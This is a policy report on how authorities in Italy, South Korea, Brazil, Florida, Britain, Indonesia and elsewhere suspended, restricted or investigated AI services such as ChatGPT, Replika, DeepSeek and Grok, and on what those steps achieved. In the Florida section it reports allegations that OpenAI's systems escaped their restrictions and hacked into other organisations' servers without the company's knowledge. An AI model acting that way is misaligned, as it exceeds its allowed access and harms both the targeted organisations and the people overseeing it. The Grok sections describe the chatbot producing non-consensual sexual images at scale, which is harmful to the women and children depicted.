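Between 2023 and 2025, data protection authorities in three countries stopped an AI service, or part of one, before they had finished investigating it. Italy's authority, the Garante, did this to the companion chatbot Replika, to ChatGPT and to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. South Korea halted new downloads of DeepSeek, and Brazil stopped Meta from training AI on its users' posts. All five cases relied on privacy law. Florida is instead asking a court to restrict ChatGPT.

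### ChatGPT in Italy

The ChatGPT case began on 20 March 2023, when a software bug showed some users the titles of strangers' conversations. The bug may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the breach potentially affected 440 people in Italy, where ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users. OpenAI reported the breach to the Irish regulator, but the Garante learned of it from the press.

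Ten days after the bug, the Garante's president issued an emergency order, which the full board later ratified. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) explains that the order used a GDPR power to temporarily limit the processing of personal data. In the order, the Garante said that OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information and did not check users' ages. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing it, so the order effectively stopped the service. OpenAI blocked users in Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

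The Garante had skipped the milder steps, sending its first request for information on 4 April, five days after the order. It met OpenAI by video the next day, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven of them before ChatGPT could return and the other two afterwards. The table groups the nine conditions by subject.

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI reported |
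|---|---|---|
| Tell users and non-users how it trains on their data | 30 April | New privacy notice, with a link before sign-up |
| Let people object, correct errors or have data deleted | 30 April | Online forms; still researching how to correct errors |
| Stop relying on the user contract as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" instead |
| Ask users their age | 30 April | Users state their age; teenagers confirm a parent's consent |
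| Verify users' ages | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Hired the age-checking firm Yoti |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Newspaper interview, adverts in two papers, a web page and a planned video |

On 28 April OpenAI wrote that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned that day, after four weeks.

The last two conditions allow a rough comparison, because OpenAI had to meet them after its service was running again. It narrowly met the timetable for age checks, submitting a list of options on 31 May and naming Yoti on 29 September. But it launched the campaign on the day of the deadline without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which objected three days later and again in June. The Garante had reserved the right to take urgent action if OpenAI fell short, but it left ChatGPT running. The comparison suggests that the prospect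 of staying offline had made OpenAI more careful to comply. However, the campaign also needed the regulator's approval, which made it harder to complete than a new web form.

When ChatGPT reopened, anyone in Italy could see the new privacy notice and the age question on its website, although a child could get past the question by lying. OpenAI's account of how it filtered personal data out of its training material was much harder to check. The Garante's detailed decision in 2024 assessed ChatGPT as it had been on the day of the emergency order, not the reopened service. In that decision, the Garante did say that the problem of inaccurate answers was far from solved. The suspension therefore changed what users could see and do, but it led mostly to formal compliance on what happened inside the model.

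### The fine that followed

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6 percent of the company's 2023 revenue. €9 million was for the missing notices, legal basis and age checks, €320,000 was for failing to report the data breach to the Garante, and the remaining €5.68 million was for the mishandled campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

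More than a third of the fine was thus for breaking a condition of OpenAI's return. In principle this is how tit-for-tat should work, but the penalty came almost 18 months after the missed deadline. The rest was for conduct from before the suspension, which OpenAI had since partly corrected. The Garante counted those corrections in its favour, and it had said in 2023 that the investigation would continue. Still, a company that makes changes quickly to get its service back may be disappointed to receive a large fine as well. But if regulators dropped earlier violations once a service reopened, a provider could launch an unlawful product and fix it only when someone complained.

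OpenAI sued, and in March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later it annulled the Garante's entire decision. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) deals only with which regulator was in charge. OpenAI had no European establishment when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act. In February 2024 the Irish regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its establishment in the European Union, which made Ireland the lead authority under the GDPR. The judge held that the Garante should then have handed over the case, although it had lawfully opened proceedings in January.

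The Garante had sent Ireland the complaint about inaccurate answers, which it considered a continuing violation, and kept the violations it considered finished. The judge found no legal basis for that distinction and ruled that competence is determined at the time an authority takes its final decision. Other European authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the alleged violations and describes a company's choice of European base as "a strategic lever for risk management". Public reports don't make clear whether the Garante has taken the case to Italy's Court of Cassation. For now, OpenAI owes nothing and doesn't have to run the second campaign. According to Cross-Border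 Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had disappeared from the Garante's website before the ruling.

The lawsuit did not challenge the 2023 suspension. The judge also noted that any authority concerned may take provisional measures in urgent cases, even when another country's authority leads. Italy could therefore urgently suspend a chatbot from a Dublin-based provider for up to three months, but would struggle to fine the provider afterwards. Although a fine comes before a suspension on the enforcement pyramid, it may be harder to impose for a national authority in Europe that is not in the lead.

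### Replika

On 2 February 2023, eight weeks before the ChatGPT order, the Garante used the same emergency power against Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. As with ChatGPT, it went straight to an order. Press reports and tests had shown Replika giving sexual replies unsuitable for children. Its American maker, Luka, said minors could not use it, but asked new users only for a name, email address and gender.

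The Garante lifted the restriction in June 2023, subject to conditions that included age checks and better privacy information. Luka had also restricted erotic role-play worldwide in February, then restored it in March for people who had joined before the change. The timing suggests a link with the Italian order, but Luka may have had other reasons, such as its standing with app stores.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. This time, its technical staff had examined the age check that Luka was using after the suspension, and they found that it still had several faults, which showed that Luka had only partly kept its promise. But this finding came 22 months after the Garante had lifted the restriction, and a child could have exploited the faults during that time. The ruling in OpenAI's case would help Luka only if Luka also had a recognised base in another EU country.

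### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's chatbot gained millions of downloads within days in January 2025 (Garante Privacy, 2026). On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and where they kept it, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

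This time the Garante had tried a milder step first, and the companies' reply gave it little reason to wait. But its order depended on compliance by companies that did not accept its authority. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but the website stayed reachable from Italy for at least some time. The Garante never announced conditions for the service's return, so there were no promised changes to check. Italy's competition authority later had more success with the same company. It opened a case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about false answers, and closed it after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings.

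South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, also began with written questions, on 31 January. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law when it launched. The commission recommended that DeepSeek pause the service while making improvements. DeepSeek agreed, and its app became unavailable in the Korean app stores on 15 February. People who had already installed the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

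During the pause, the commission inspected the service and found that DeepSeek had been sending what Korean users typed to a cloud company owned by ByteDance without the users' consent. DeepSeek said it had stopped these transfers on 10 April. It also published a privacy policy in Korean and added an age check, and downloads resumed on 28 April. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the text it had already transferred and to report back on its corrections. The commission had found the transfers through its own technical analysis, so it could check again whether they had stopped, but it is much harder to confirm that text has been deleted from a server in Beijing.

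South Korea got more cooperation from DeepSeek than Italy's Garante did, over the same few months and in response to similar complaints. It asked for less, since existing users kept their access, and it negotiated the pause instead of imposing it. This fits responsive regulation well, but DeepSeek may have cared more about the Korean market or found Korean law easier to satisfy than the GDPR.

### A whole service or one function

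Brazil's data protection authority suspended only one of Meta's uses of data. On 26 June 2024, Meta had introduced a privacy policy that allowed it to train AI on what people posted on its platforms. On 2 July the authority suspended that part of the policy as a preventive measure, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta disobeyed. It objected to Meta's legal basis, how poorly Meta informed users, the difficulty of opting out and the use of children's data. It did not issue a warning or reprimand first.

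Facebook and Instagram stayed open, but Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil, although the order had not required this. On 30 August the authority let training go ahead under a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler objection form, and exclude the accounts of under-18s for the time being. Users in Brazil could see the notice and try the form, but they would need Meta's own records to check whether it had stopped training for those eight weeks or later left out the children's posts.

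| Case | What stopped | How long | Main change | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | Processing of Italian users' data | 20 weeks | Age check, privacy notice | Regulator tested the age check and found faults |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Whole service | 4 weeks | Notices, opt-outs, age question | Partly visible to users; otherwise the company's letters |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Processing of Italian users' data | No announced end | None agreed | Nothing to check |
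| DeepSeek, South Korea | New downloads | 10 weeks | End of data transfers, privacy policy, age check | Regulator's technical analysis, company reports |
| Meta, Brazil | Training on personal data | 8 weeks | Notices, easier opt-out, no children's data | Notices visible to users; training not |

A narrow order puts most of the burden on the company and very little on its users, so a regulator can keep it in force for longer. Meta's withdrawal of its AI features shows one way a company can shift some of that burden back to the public and perhaps turn users against the regulator.

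But the regulator can only switch off a single function if the fault lies in that function. It could do so with an image tool, such as the one behind the abuse that led to blocks on the chatbot Grok. In the ChatGPT case, the Garante could have dealt with some of the problems by stopping OpenAI from training on Italian users' conversations and demanding an age check while the chatbot stayed open. Such an order would not have dealt with inaccurate answers or data already used in training, because both affected the whole model, but the four-week shutdown didn't solve those problems either. In hindsight, the main advantage of stopping all of ChatGPT was the pressure it put on OpenAI.

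### What the Italian ban cost

Italy's ban began suddenly and didn't apply in neighbouring countries, so researchers could use it to estimate what people lose without a chatbot. Most of them studied programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 professionals in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website for storing and publishing code. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

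That figure refers to the chance that a developer would publish a finished version of some software on a given day, which averaged 2.4 percent and fell by about 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation. Three other measures of activity showed no clear change for this group, and none of the four measures clearly changed for other developers. If these eight comparisons were independent, there would be about a one in three chance of seeing at least one such result by luck alone.

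A year later, the two economists replaced the paper with a larger one that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison countries and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Experienced developers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as debugging. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days after the ban, and the quality of their work rose. A possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong about code at the time, and beginners would have found its errors hardest to spot. The paper cites a test in which ChatGPT answered 52 percent of 517 programming questions incorrectly.

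*Beyond Code* (2025), by contrast, reports that Italian developers' productivity fell 8.7 percent immediately after the ban. These studies use different samples and define output differently, so it is hard to say whether the ban slightly hurt or slightly helped programmers, but they make a large and lasting loss unlikely.

Research on financial markets has reported more dramatic effects. The accounting researchers Jeremy Bertomeu, Yupeng Lin, Yibin Liu and Zhenghui Ni compared Italian companies by how exposed their business was to generative AI, and found that the more exposed companies had stock returns about 9 percent lower during the ban. They also found that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts. The result for analysts is plausible, because ChatGPT could already summarise company documents. But losing a chatbot for four weeks is very unlikely to have reduced a company's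 value by 9 percent. Investors may have feared stricter regulation, or other news that month may have affected the same companies.

These studies cover the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, few businesses depended on it, and programmers could turn to alternatives. A suspension today would do much more harm to an office that has built a model into its daily work. None of the studies measured the ban's benefits, such as how many people used the new form to keep their data out of training.

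### Ways round a suspension

Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Guides to doing this appeared online immediately. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other European countries and found significantly more use of tools for bypassing blocks in Italy. They measured this using Google searches about VPNs and traffic on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. *Beyond Code* also found a rise in VPN searches, which ended when the ban did. Search data don't show how many people got around the ban, or how many were looking for ChatGPT rather than something else.

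If many users did get around the block with VPNs, the studies of programmers underestimate the harm a complete ban would do. VPNs also weaken the protection that a suspension offers. An Italian teenager who reached ChatGPT through a Dutch server met no age check, and OpenAI still received whatever the teenager typed. But a suspension that keeps out most users still costs the provider money and gives it a reason to negotiate.

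People can also reach the same technology through another company's product. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, worked throughout the Italian ban. An order against one provider does not automatically bind the firms that build on its models. To include them, a regulator would have to cut off many more businesses, some of which may have done nothing wrong. Users can also switch to competitors, and if those services have the same faults, the users may be no safer.

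A suspension is least effective when people can download the model's weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, ten days before the Italian order, under a licence that let anyone copy and modify them. Microsoft and Amazon were soon offering R1 from their own data centres. DeepSeek could not have recalled those copies even if it had wanted to obey the Garante in full.

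How much it matters that people can still run copies of a suspended model depends on the harm. The Garante was worried about Italians' data going to companies in China, and a copy of R1 running on a laptop in Milan sends nothing to China. Such copies were harmless in that respect, and perhaps even useful, since they gave people a safer way to use the model. But if a regulator suspended a model because it gave usable instructions for making a weapon, every copy would be as dangerous as the original. The regulator could still pursue websites that host the weights and companies that sell access to them, but it couldn't pursue every private copy. A check before release can stop the weights of such a model from being published, while a suspension comes after people have already downloaded them.

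### Asking a court first

In the United States, a state official who wants to restrict a chatbot usually has to convince a judge. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman earlier in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged users to kill themselves and helped people plan violent attacks. On 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the lawsuit continued.

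According to the Dominican Republic Post, Uthmeier wants OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT, stop giving it human traits, stop advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable, and stop it from prompting users to carry on once it has answered them. He did not ask the court to switch ChatGPT off for everyone, despite headlines about blocking it, but he does want OpenAI to halt further development until a third party has approved its safeguards. None of the five privacy cases required an independent third party's approval before resuming. If the court granted that request and the third party tested the models properly, OpenAI could continue development only once its compliance had been verified.

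The request relies partly on new incidents. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reports that Florida cites cases in which OpenAI's systems escaped their restrictions, hacked into other organisations' servers and got into government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge. The alleged targets include the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian health database. Uthmeier also relied on Altman's statement to the United Nations Security Council, a few days earlier, that humanity could "lose control of the future of AI". Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, writes that Uthmeier believes the company has admitted it can't regulate its own technology. It is fair to hold a company to what its chief executive tells the United Nations, but other executives may now hesitate to warn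 the public about their own products.

On the question of minors, OpenAI can point to ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version it launched in August. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, notes that OpenAI could respond to an injunction by changing the product nationwide or only for people in Florida. Limiting the changes to Florida would be practical for age limits and advertising, but much less so for a halt to development, because OpenAI doesn't train a separate model for each state. One state judge could then decide what people everywhere get to use. Companies can challenge such restrictions, and federal law might override some of them.

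The court route is slower than a regulator's order, but it gives the company a hearing first. The Garante stopped ChatGPT ten days after the bug and first met OpenAI six days after that. In Florida, OpenAI can dispute the evidence before any restriction applies, and the state must normally show that it is likely to win and that waiting would do serious harm. If a service is hurting people, they remain exposed during the litigation, part of which may have nothing to do with safety. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that the Florida lawsuit spent time in a federal court before a judge there sent it back to the state court in September. By early December, more than two months after Uthmeier's request, there was no report of a ruling on the injunction.

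## What happened when many countries responded to the same Grok abuse?

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on Musk's social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and have it undress them with a short instruction. According to Dataconomy, separate analyses by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women from late December and January. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The research group AI Forensics studied images in posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of them. Of those images, 81 percent showed people who appeared to be women (Computer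 Weekly, 2026).

Within a month, at least six authorities had taken formal steps over Grok. They were all responding to one provider and one kind of harm, so this is the closest thing there is to a natural experiment on how regulators escalate. It is still a poor experiment, because in mid-January xAI announced a change for all Grok users, including those in countries that had taken no action.

### The first month

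On 2 January, after a member of parliament complained about altered pictures of women, India's IT ministry directed X to review Grok's technology, procedures and governance (LexisNexis, *IT Ministry orders X to 'audit' and cease morphed pictures of women*, 2026). X first replied five days later that it was "in compliance" with Indian law (LexisNexis, *X tells IT Ministry it is 'in compliance' with Indian law*, 2026). The ministry found this inadequate and asked what X had done about the images and how it would prevent more. On 11 January, government sources said that X had accepted its mistake and promised to comply, and that about 3,500 items had been blocked (LexisNexis, *X 'accepts its mistake', assures it will comply with Indian laws*, 2026).

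This looks a lot like responsive regulation. The ministry gave an instruction, rejected a weak answer, issued a warning and got an admission within nine days, without cutting off anyone's access. But the report of that admission comes from unnamed officials, not from X. Blocking 3,500 items also hides only existing pictures, and Grok could have made more immediately.

Indonesia blocked Grok much sooner. Its communications ministry announced an investigation on 7 January and imposed the block on 10 January, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access* (2026). The ministry initially found that Grok had no effective safeguards to stop people from making pornography out of real photographs of Indonesian residents, as Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*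 (2026) reports.

According to DW, Malaysia's communications regulator blocked Grok a day later, saying people had repeatedly used it to make obscene and non-consensual images. The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reports that the regulator also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings but did not specify what these would involve. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January.

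In Britain, Ofcom began by writing to X on 5 January, giving it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). X met the deadline, and xAI replied the same day, though it was answering journalists' questions with an automated message that read "Legacy Media Lies". Ofcom was not satisfied with the initial response, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, and opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. It sent X legally binding requests for information the following week. The European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act on 26 January.

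The day counts in the table start on 2 January, the date of the earliest official step listed, because news of the abuse has no single start date.

| Authority | First step | Highest step reached | Days to first binding measure | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Direction to review Grok, 2 January | Warning after an inadequate reply | 0, if the direction was binding | X promised to comply, 11 January |
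| Indonesia | Investigation, 7 January | Block for 22 days | 8 | Access restored on conditions, 1 February |
| Malaysia | Steps against the platform before the block | Block for 12 days | 9 | Access restored under monitoring, 23 January |
| Philippines | Block, 16 January | Block for 5 days | 14 | Access restored, 21 January |
| United Kingdom | Private contact, 5 January | Formal investigation | 17 to 21 (information requests) | No findings yet, 14 October |
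| European Commission | Formal case, 26 January | Formal case | Case opened on day 24 | No outcome yet, 3 December |

The binding measures in the fourth column differ greatly. An Ofcom information request obliges X to answer, while a block cuts off access to Grok across a whole country. Ofcom contacted the company two days before Indonesia announced anything, but had not reached a decision nine months later.

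### What xAI changed, and why

Late on 14 January, xAI said it had limited image editing for all Grok users. Muvija M (2026), in *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*, linked the change to concerns among regulators around the world. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise, that Grok would stop undressing real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal. Both reports could be right if xAI set some limits everywhere and stricter ones where the law required them. Ofcom welcomed the change as a measure covering "the Grok account" on X, so it is unclear how much the separate Grok app changed.

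Nobody can say which regulator caused this. By the evening of 14 January, two countries had blocked Grok, India had rejected one answer and obtained a promise, and Ofcom had opened a case that could end in a fine of 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue. Newspapers had been covering the abuse throughout. All of this happened within 13 days, and xAI has not said which pressure mattered most. It may have worried more about its customers, advertisers or the app stores than about any government.

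The Philippine block and the Commission's formal case both came after X changed the tool on 14 January, so neither can have caused the change unless xAI saw them coming. The dates also don't show that blocks worked better than threats. India had only issued a warning when X promised to comply, three days before the change.

The promise to follow local law suggests that what each country's law prohibited mattered, whichever step its regulator had reached. British law, for example, already banned sharing an intimate image of someone without consent, but it didn't ban creating or requesting one until 6 February. A provider that adjusts its product to each country's law has little reason to protect people where the law doesn't require it, even if the regulator is angry.

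Another reason the countries can't be compared is that xAI's changes applied worldwide. If Indonesia's block alone had persuaded xAI to act, users in Britain and Brazil would have got the same change on the same day. A researcher who compared the three countries in February would have found no difference and might have concluded that blocks don't work.

A better comparison would have focused on the features that xAI restricted only in some countries. Researchers could have sent the same requests, with photographs of consenting adults, from accounts in a dozen countries before and after each announcement. Differences between countries would have shown where local law or pressure made Grok stricter. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

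### Did Grok stop?

The available evidence suggests that xAI's restrictions were incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people on request, even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This was a direct, independent test of the conduct regulators had objected to, but the article gives neither a date nor a failure rate, so we can't tell whether the restrictions had stopped most such images or hardly any. By February, Brazil's authorities had also judged X's corrective measures insufficient, Sun reported.

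IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that another investigation in June found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still hosted on Grok's platform, months after xAI pledged to improve. This is weaker evidence about the image tool, because pictures can stay online long after the tool has stopped making new ones. But that difference hardly matters to the women pictured, and any promise that covered only new images did not help them.

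Ofcom has done its own testing. Its *Transparency notice* (2023), which it updates as it plans new research, says that staff would examine X, including Grok on X, in February and March 2026 from accounts that Ofcom controlled. Digital Policy Alert (2026) calls this a behavioural audit. The results may be the best evidence anyone has of whether the January restrictions worked, because Ofcom can compare what its researchers saw with what it legally compelled X to disclose. Ofcom has not published the results, so other regulators and the public cannot yet use them. It may be saving them for a formal decision that X could challenge.

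The News International reports that on 14 October Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok. If xAI was still adding restrictions nine months after its first announcement, the earlier ones had probably left gaps. No independent test of the October restrictions seems to have appeared yet.

Outsiders also face a legal obstacle to testing Grok for the worst abuse. Ofcom (2026) explained in its February update that possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime in Britain even if a computer made it. A journalist who checked whether Grok would still undress a child would commit a serious offence if it did. Independent tests will therefore mostly involve adults, and regulators who rely on the press will learn least about sexual images of children. Somebody with legal authority has to test for those.

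One change is easier to trace to Ofcom's investigation. While gathering evidence, Ofcom found that accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults could sometimes reach pornography on X. It raised this with the company, which changed its systems immediately, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The company made the change while a fine was still possible. Ofcom then set aside the part of its case about children's access to harmful material. It made no findings on that part but kept the right to return to it.

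Tit-for-tat requires this sort of forgiveness. But the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that started the case, so this is little evidence of whether the same approach would have fixed the image tool. Ofcom is still investigating illegal content, which covers X's duties concerning child abuse images.

Some victims have gone to court rather than wait for regulators. The Star's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI seeks order to stop Grok* (2026) reports that a British lawmaker who is suing xAI over fake sexualised images of herself said in July that she was asking a court to order that Grok be unable to make more. Such an order would protect only her, but it would be unusually easy to verify because she could consent to a test with her own photographs.

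### Restoring access on conditions

Indonesia and Malaysia had been blocking Grok for a few days when xAI announced its restrictions. Neither lifted its block at once, and the Philippines imposed its own two days after the announcement. All three governments evidently thought the announcement was not enough, and they differed somewhat in what they accepted instead.

| Country | Length of block | What X or xAI offered | Who was to check |
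|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 5 days | Explanation and corrective actions | Cybercrime and telecommunications agencies, before lifting |
| Malaysia | 12 days | Confirmation after a meeting that safeguards were in place | Communications regulator, by later monitoring |
| Indonesia | 22 days | Letter to the minister | Communications ministry, by later testing |

The Philippines came closest to verified compliance. Its cybercrime and telecommunications agencies led a technical assessment, and a senior cybercrime official said they had checked xAI's safeguards and were satisfied, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). The official did not say how many requests they had tried or how many had failed. Five days is enough for a useful test of an image tool, but in so short a time the agencies could have accepted a demonstration by the company instead.

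Malaysia lifted its block on Grok based on X's own assurances. Officials met the company's representatives on 21 January, and Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator's statement that X had confirmed the required measures. Newswav's *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* says the regulator lifted the block after considering X's "clarifications and initial confirmations", and that monitoring would continue. The regulator accepted formal compliance and gave up its strongest source of pressure before anyone other than X had checked the measures.

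Indonesia kept its ban longest and asked X for a document. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that X wrote to the minister that it had strengthened technical protections, restricted some features, tightened its policies and internal rules, and set up incident-response procedures. The ministry said it would verify these steps and keep testing them, and threatened to block access again if violations continued. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called the letter "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process".

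On paper, this is the best design of the three. It makes a named office responsible for continuing checks and keeps the severe sanction available. However, neither X nor the ministry seems to have published the letter, and the summary contains no numerical target. "Strengthening technical protection" could mean that Grok refuses 60 percent of requests to undress someone or 99.9 percent. The ministry has apparently not published any test results either. X described steps it said it had already taken, so it isn't clear that 17 more days of blocking than in the Philippines led to any change in the product.

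None of the three countries seems to have blocked Grok again. Digital Policy Alert's timeline for Indonesia ends with the restoration. If the letter covered the kind of content that investigators found in June, the ministry had a reason to act on its threat. It may have tested Grok in Indonesia and been satisfied, or nobody may still have been testing by then. We can't tell which from outside. This uncertainty matters because other providers are watching, and they will treat a conditional restoration as unconditional if they never see a condition enforced.

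X has made much more specific commitments elsewhere. On 15 May, Ofcom accepted commitments from X on illegal hate and terrorist posts, including targets for how quickly X would review reports from British users. X now has to send Ofcom quarterly figures, and the first set showed that it had met the targets. These are X's own figures, and Ofcom remained concerned about how X handled such material despite the faster reviews, but Ofcom could see which part of the problem had improved. A similar commitment for Grok could have set a maximum failure rate on a standard set of requests and a date for the government's own retest.

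### Why Britain did not block Grok

Ofcom would have needed a court order to impose a block. In February it said that the law set a high bar for such orders and that it would not seek them routinely because of the effect on freedom of expression.

The law also makes such an order hard to get quickly. Griffiths (2026), the head of Ofcom's online safety work, explained why in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee. Ofcom can start the court process only while a service is still breaking its duties. Even an interim order, Griffiths wrote, takes about as much evidence in practice as a full one. Because Ofcom must nearly complete its investigation first, the power is not much use in an emergency.

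Under the rule about continuing breaches, Ofcom would have had to show in the Grok case that X was still in breach despite the restrictions xAI announced on 14 January, two days after the investigation opened. A provider can exploit this rule much as it can a guaranteed cure period, by restricting the feature only once a court case looks likely. Ofcom could still fine the provider for the earlier period, but fines take longer.

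Ofcom also lacked power over part of the product. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, pornography sites and services where users share material with one another. Grok's account on X falls within the Act because people see its pictures in other users' posts. A picture made privately in the separate Grok app is generally outside the Act, unless it is pornographic or users can share it with one another there. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service, though it was considering a case about age checks. On the same day, the ICO opened its own privacy investigation into both X and xAI. This partly fills the gap, because the ICO can examine how xAI developed Grok and whether xAI had suitable safeguards against misuse of personal data.

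Griffiths suggested changing the law so that a court could make an order in advance against a service that has withdrawn from Britain but could easily return. Ofcom could also get an interim order when it has grounds to suspect a breach and waiting would risk serious harm, and a single order could extend to copies of a banned site without a new hearing. He warned that going through the courts would still not be especially fast, so he raised the possibility of letting Ofcom itself require a provider to take interim action in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards.

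That last proposal would have suited the Grok case best. Ofcom could have told X to switch off the editing of real people's photographs until it had assessed the risk, and left the rest of Grok and X alone. Brazil's suspension of Meta's AI training was similarly narrow. Restricting Grok this way would have deprived few people of anything they had a right to, so Ofcom could reasonably have acted on less evidence than it would need to block a chatbot with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

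Without such a power, Ofcom depends on the threat of fines, which it has a poor record of collecting. By October it had imposed 31 fines under the Act on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, about 2 percent of the total. Most of the fined providers were small overseas sites without British assets for a court to seize. Griffiths expects large companies to pay more readily and to have assets within reach. The threat of a fine should therefore be more credible against X than against these small sites, but no provider of X's size had yet tested that expectation.

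### Fast blocks and slow investigations

The harm from delay was large. If Grok produced 1.8 million sexualised images between 20 December and the end of January, it averaged more than 40,000 a day, or nearly 300,000 a week, and must have produced them faster at the peak. Nobody can reliably remove such images once other people have saved them, and a later fine does little for the women and children in them. On these figures, a regulator needs a good reason to wait even two weeks for a provider's explanation.

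However, a national block prevents less of this harm than it seems to. It keeps people in Indonesia from using Grok unless they use a VPN, but it does not stop a man in another country from giving Grok a photograph of a woman in Jakarta. Indonesia had acted partly to protect its residents from that use of their photographs, which only a change to Grok itself could prevent. The block was therefore mainly a way to put pressure on xAI, and nobody can measure that effect.

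Ofcom defends its slower method by saying that its decisions have to survive a challenge. It said in February that such investigations typically take months and that a fair process makes the result "stick". In October its chair, Ian Cheshire, told Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week as one of two lawyers facing 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. He also said that Ofcom had not known what Grok did until it investigated.

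That is a good argument for taking time to decide whether X was at fault. Ofcom has to learn what X's managers knew, what tests they ran and how Grok's account connects to the rest of the platform before it can judge whether X assessed its risks properly. The same argument is much weaker as a reason to leave the image tool alone in the meantime. Anyone with an X account could see the pictures in early January, and a regulator did not need X's internal documents to know that Grok was making them.

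The European Commission's case shows the downside of waiting more clearly. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks of their services every year. X has produced three reports, and Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. In one, X called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a system closely related to it, so X had to include it. If she is right, X's published reports gave the Commission grounds to act without establishing how Grok worked.

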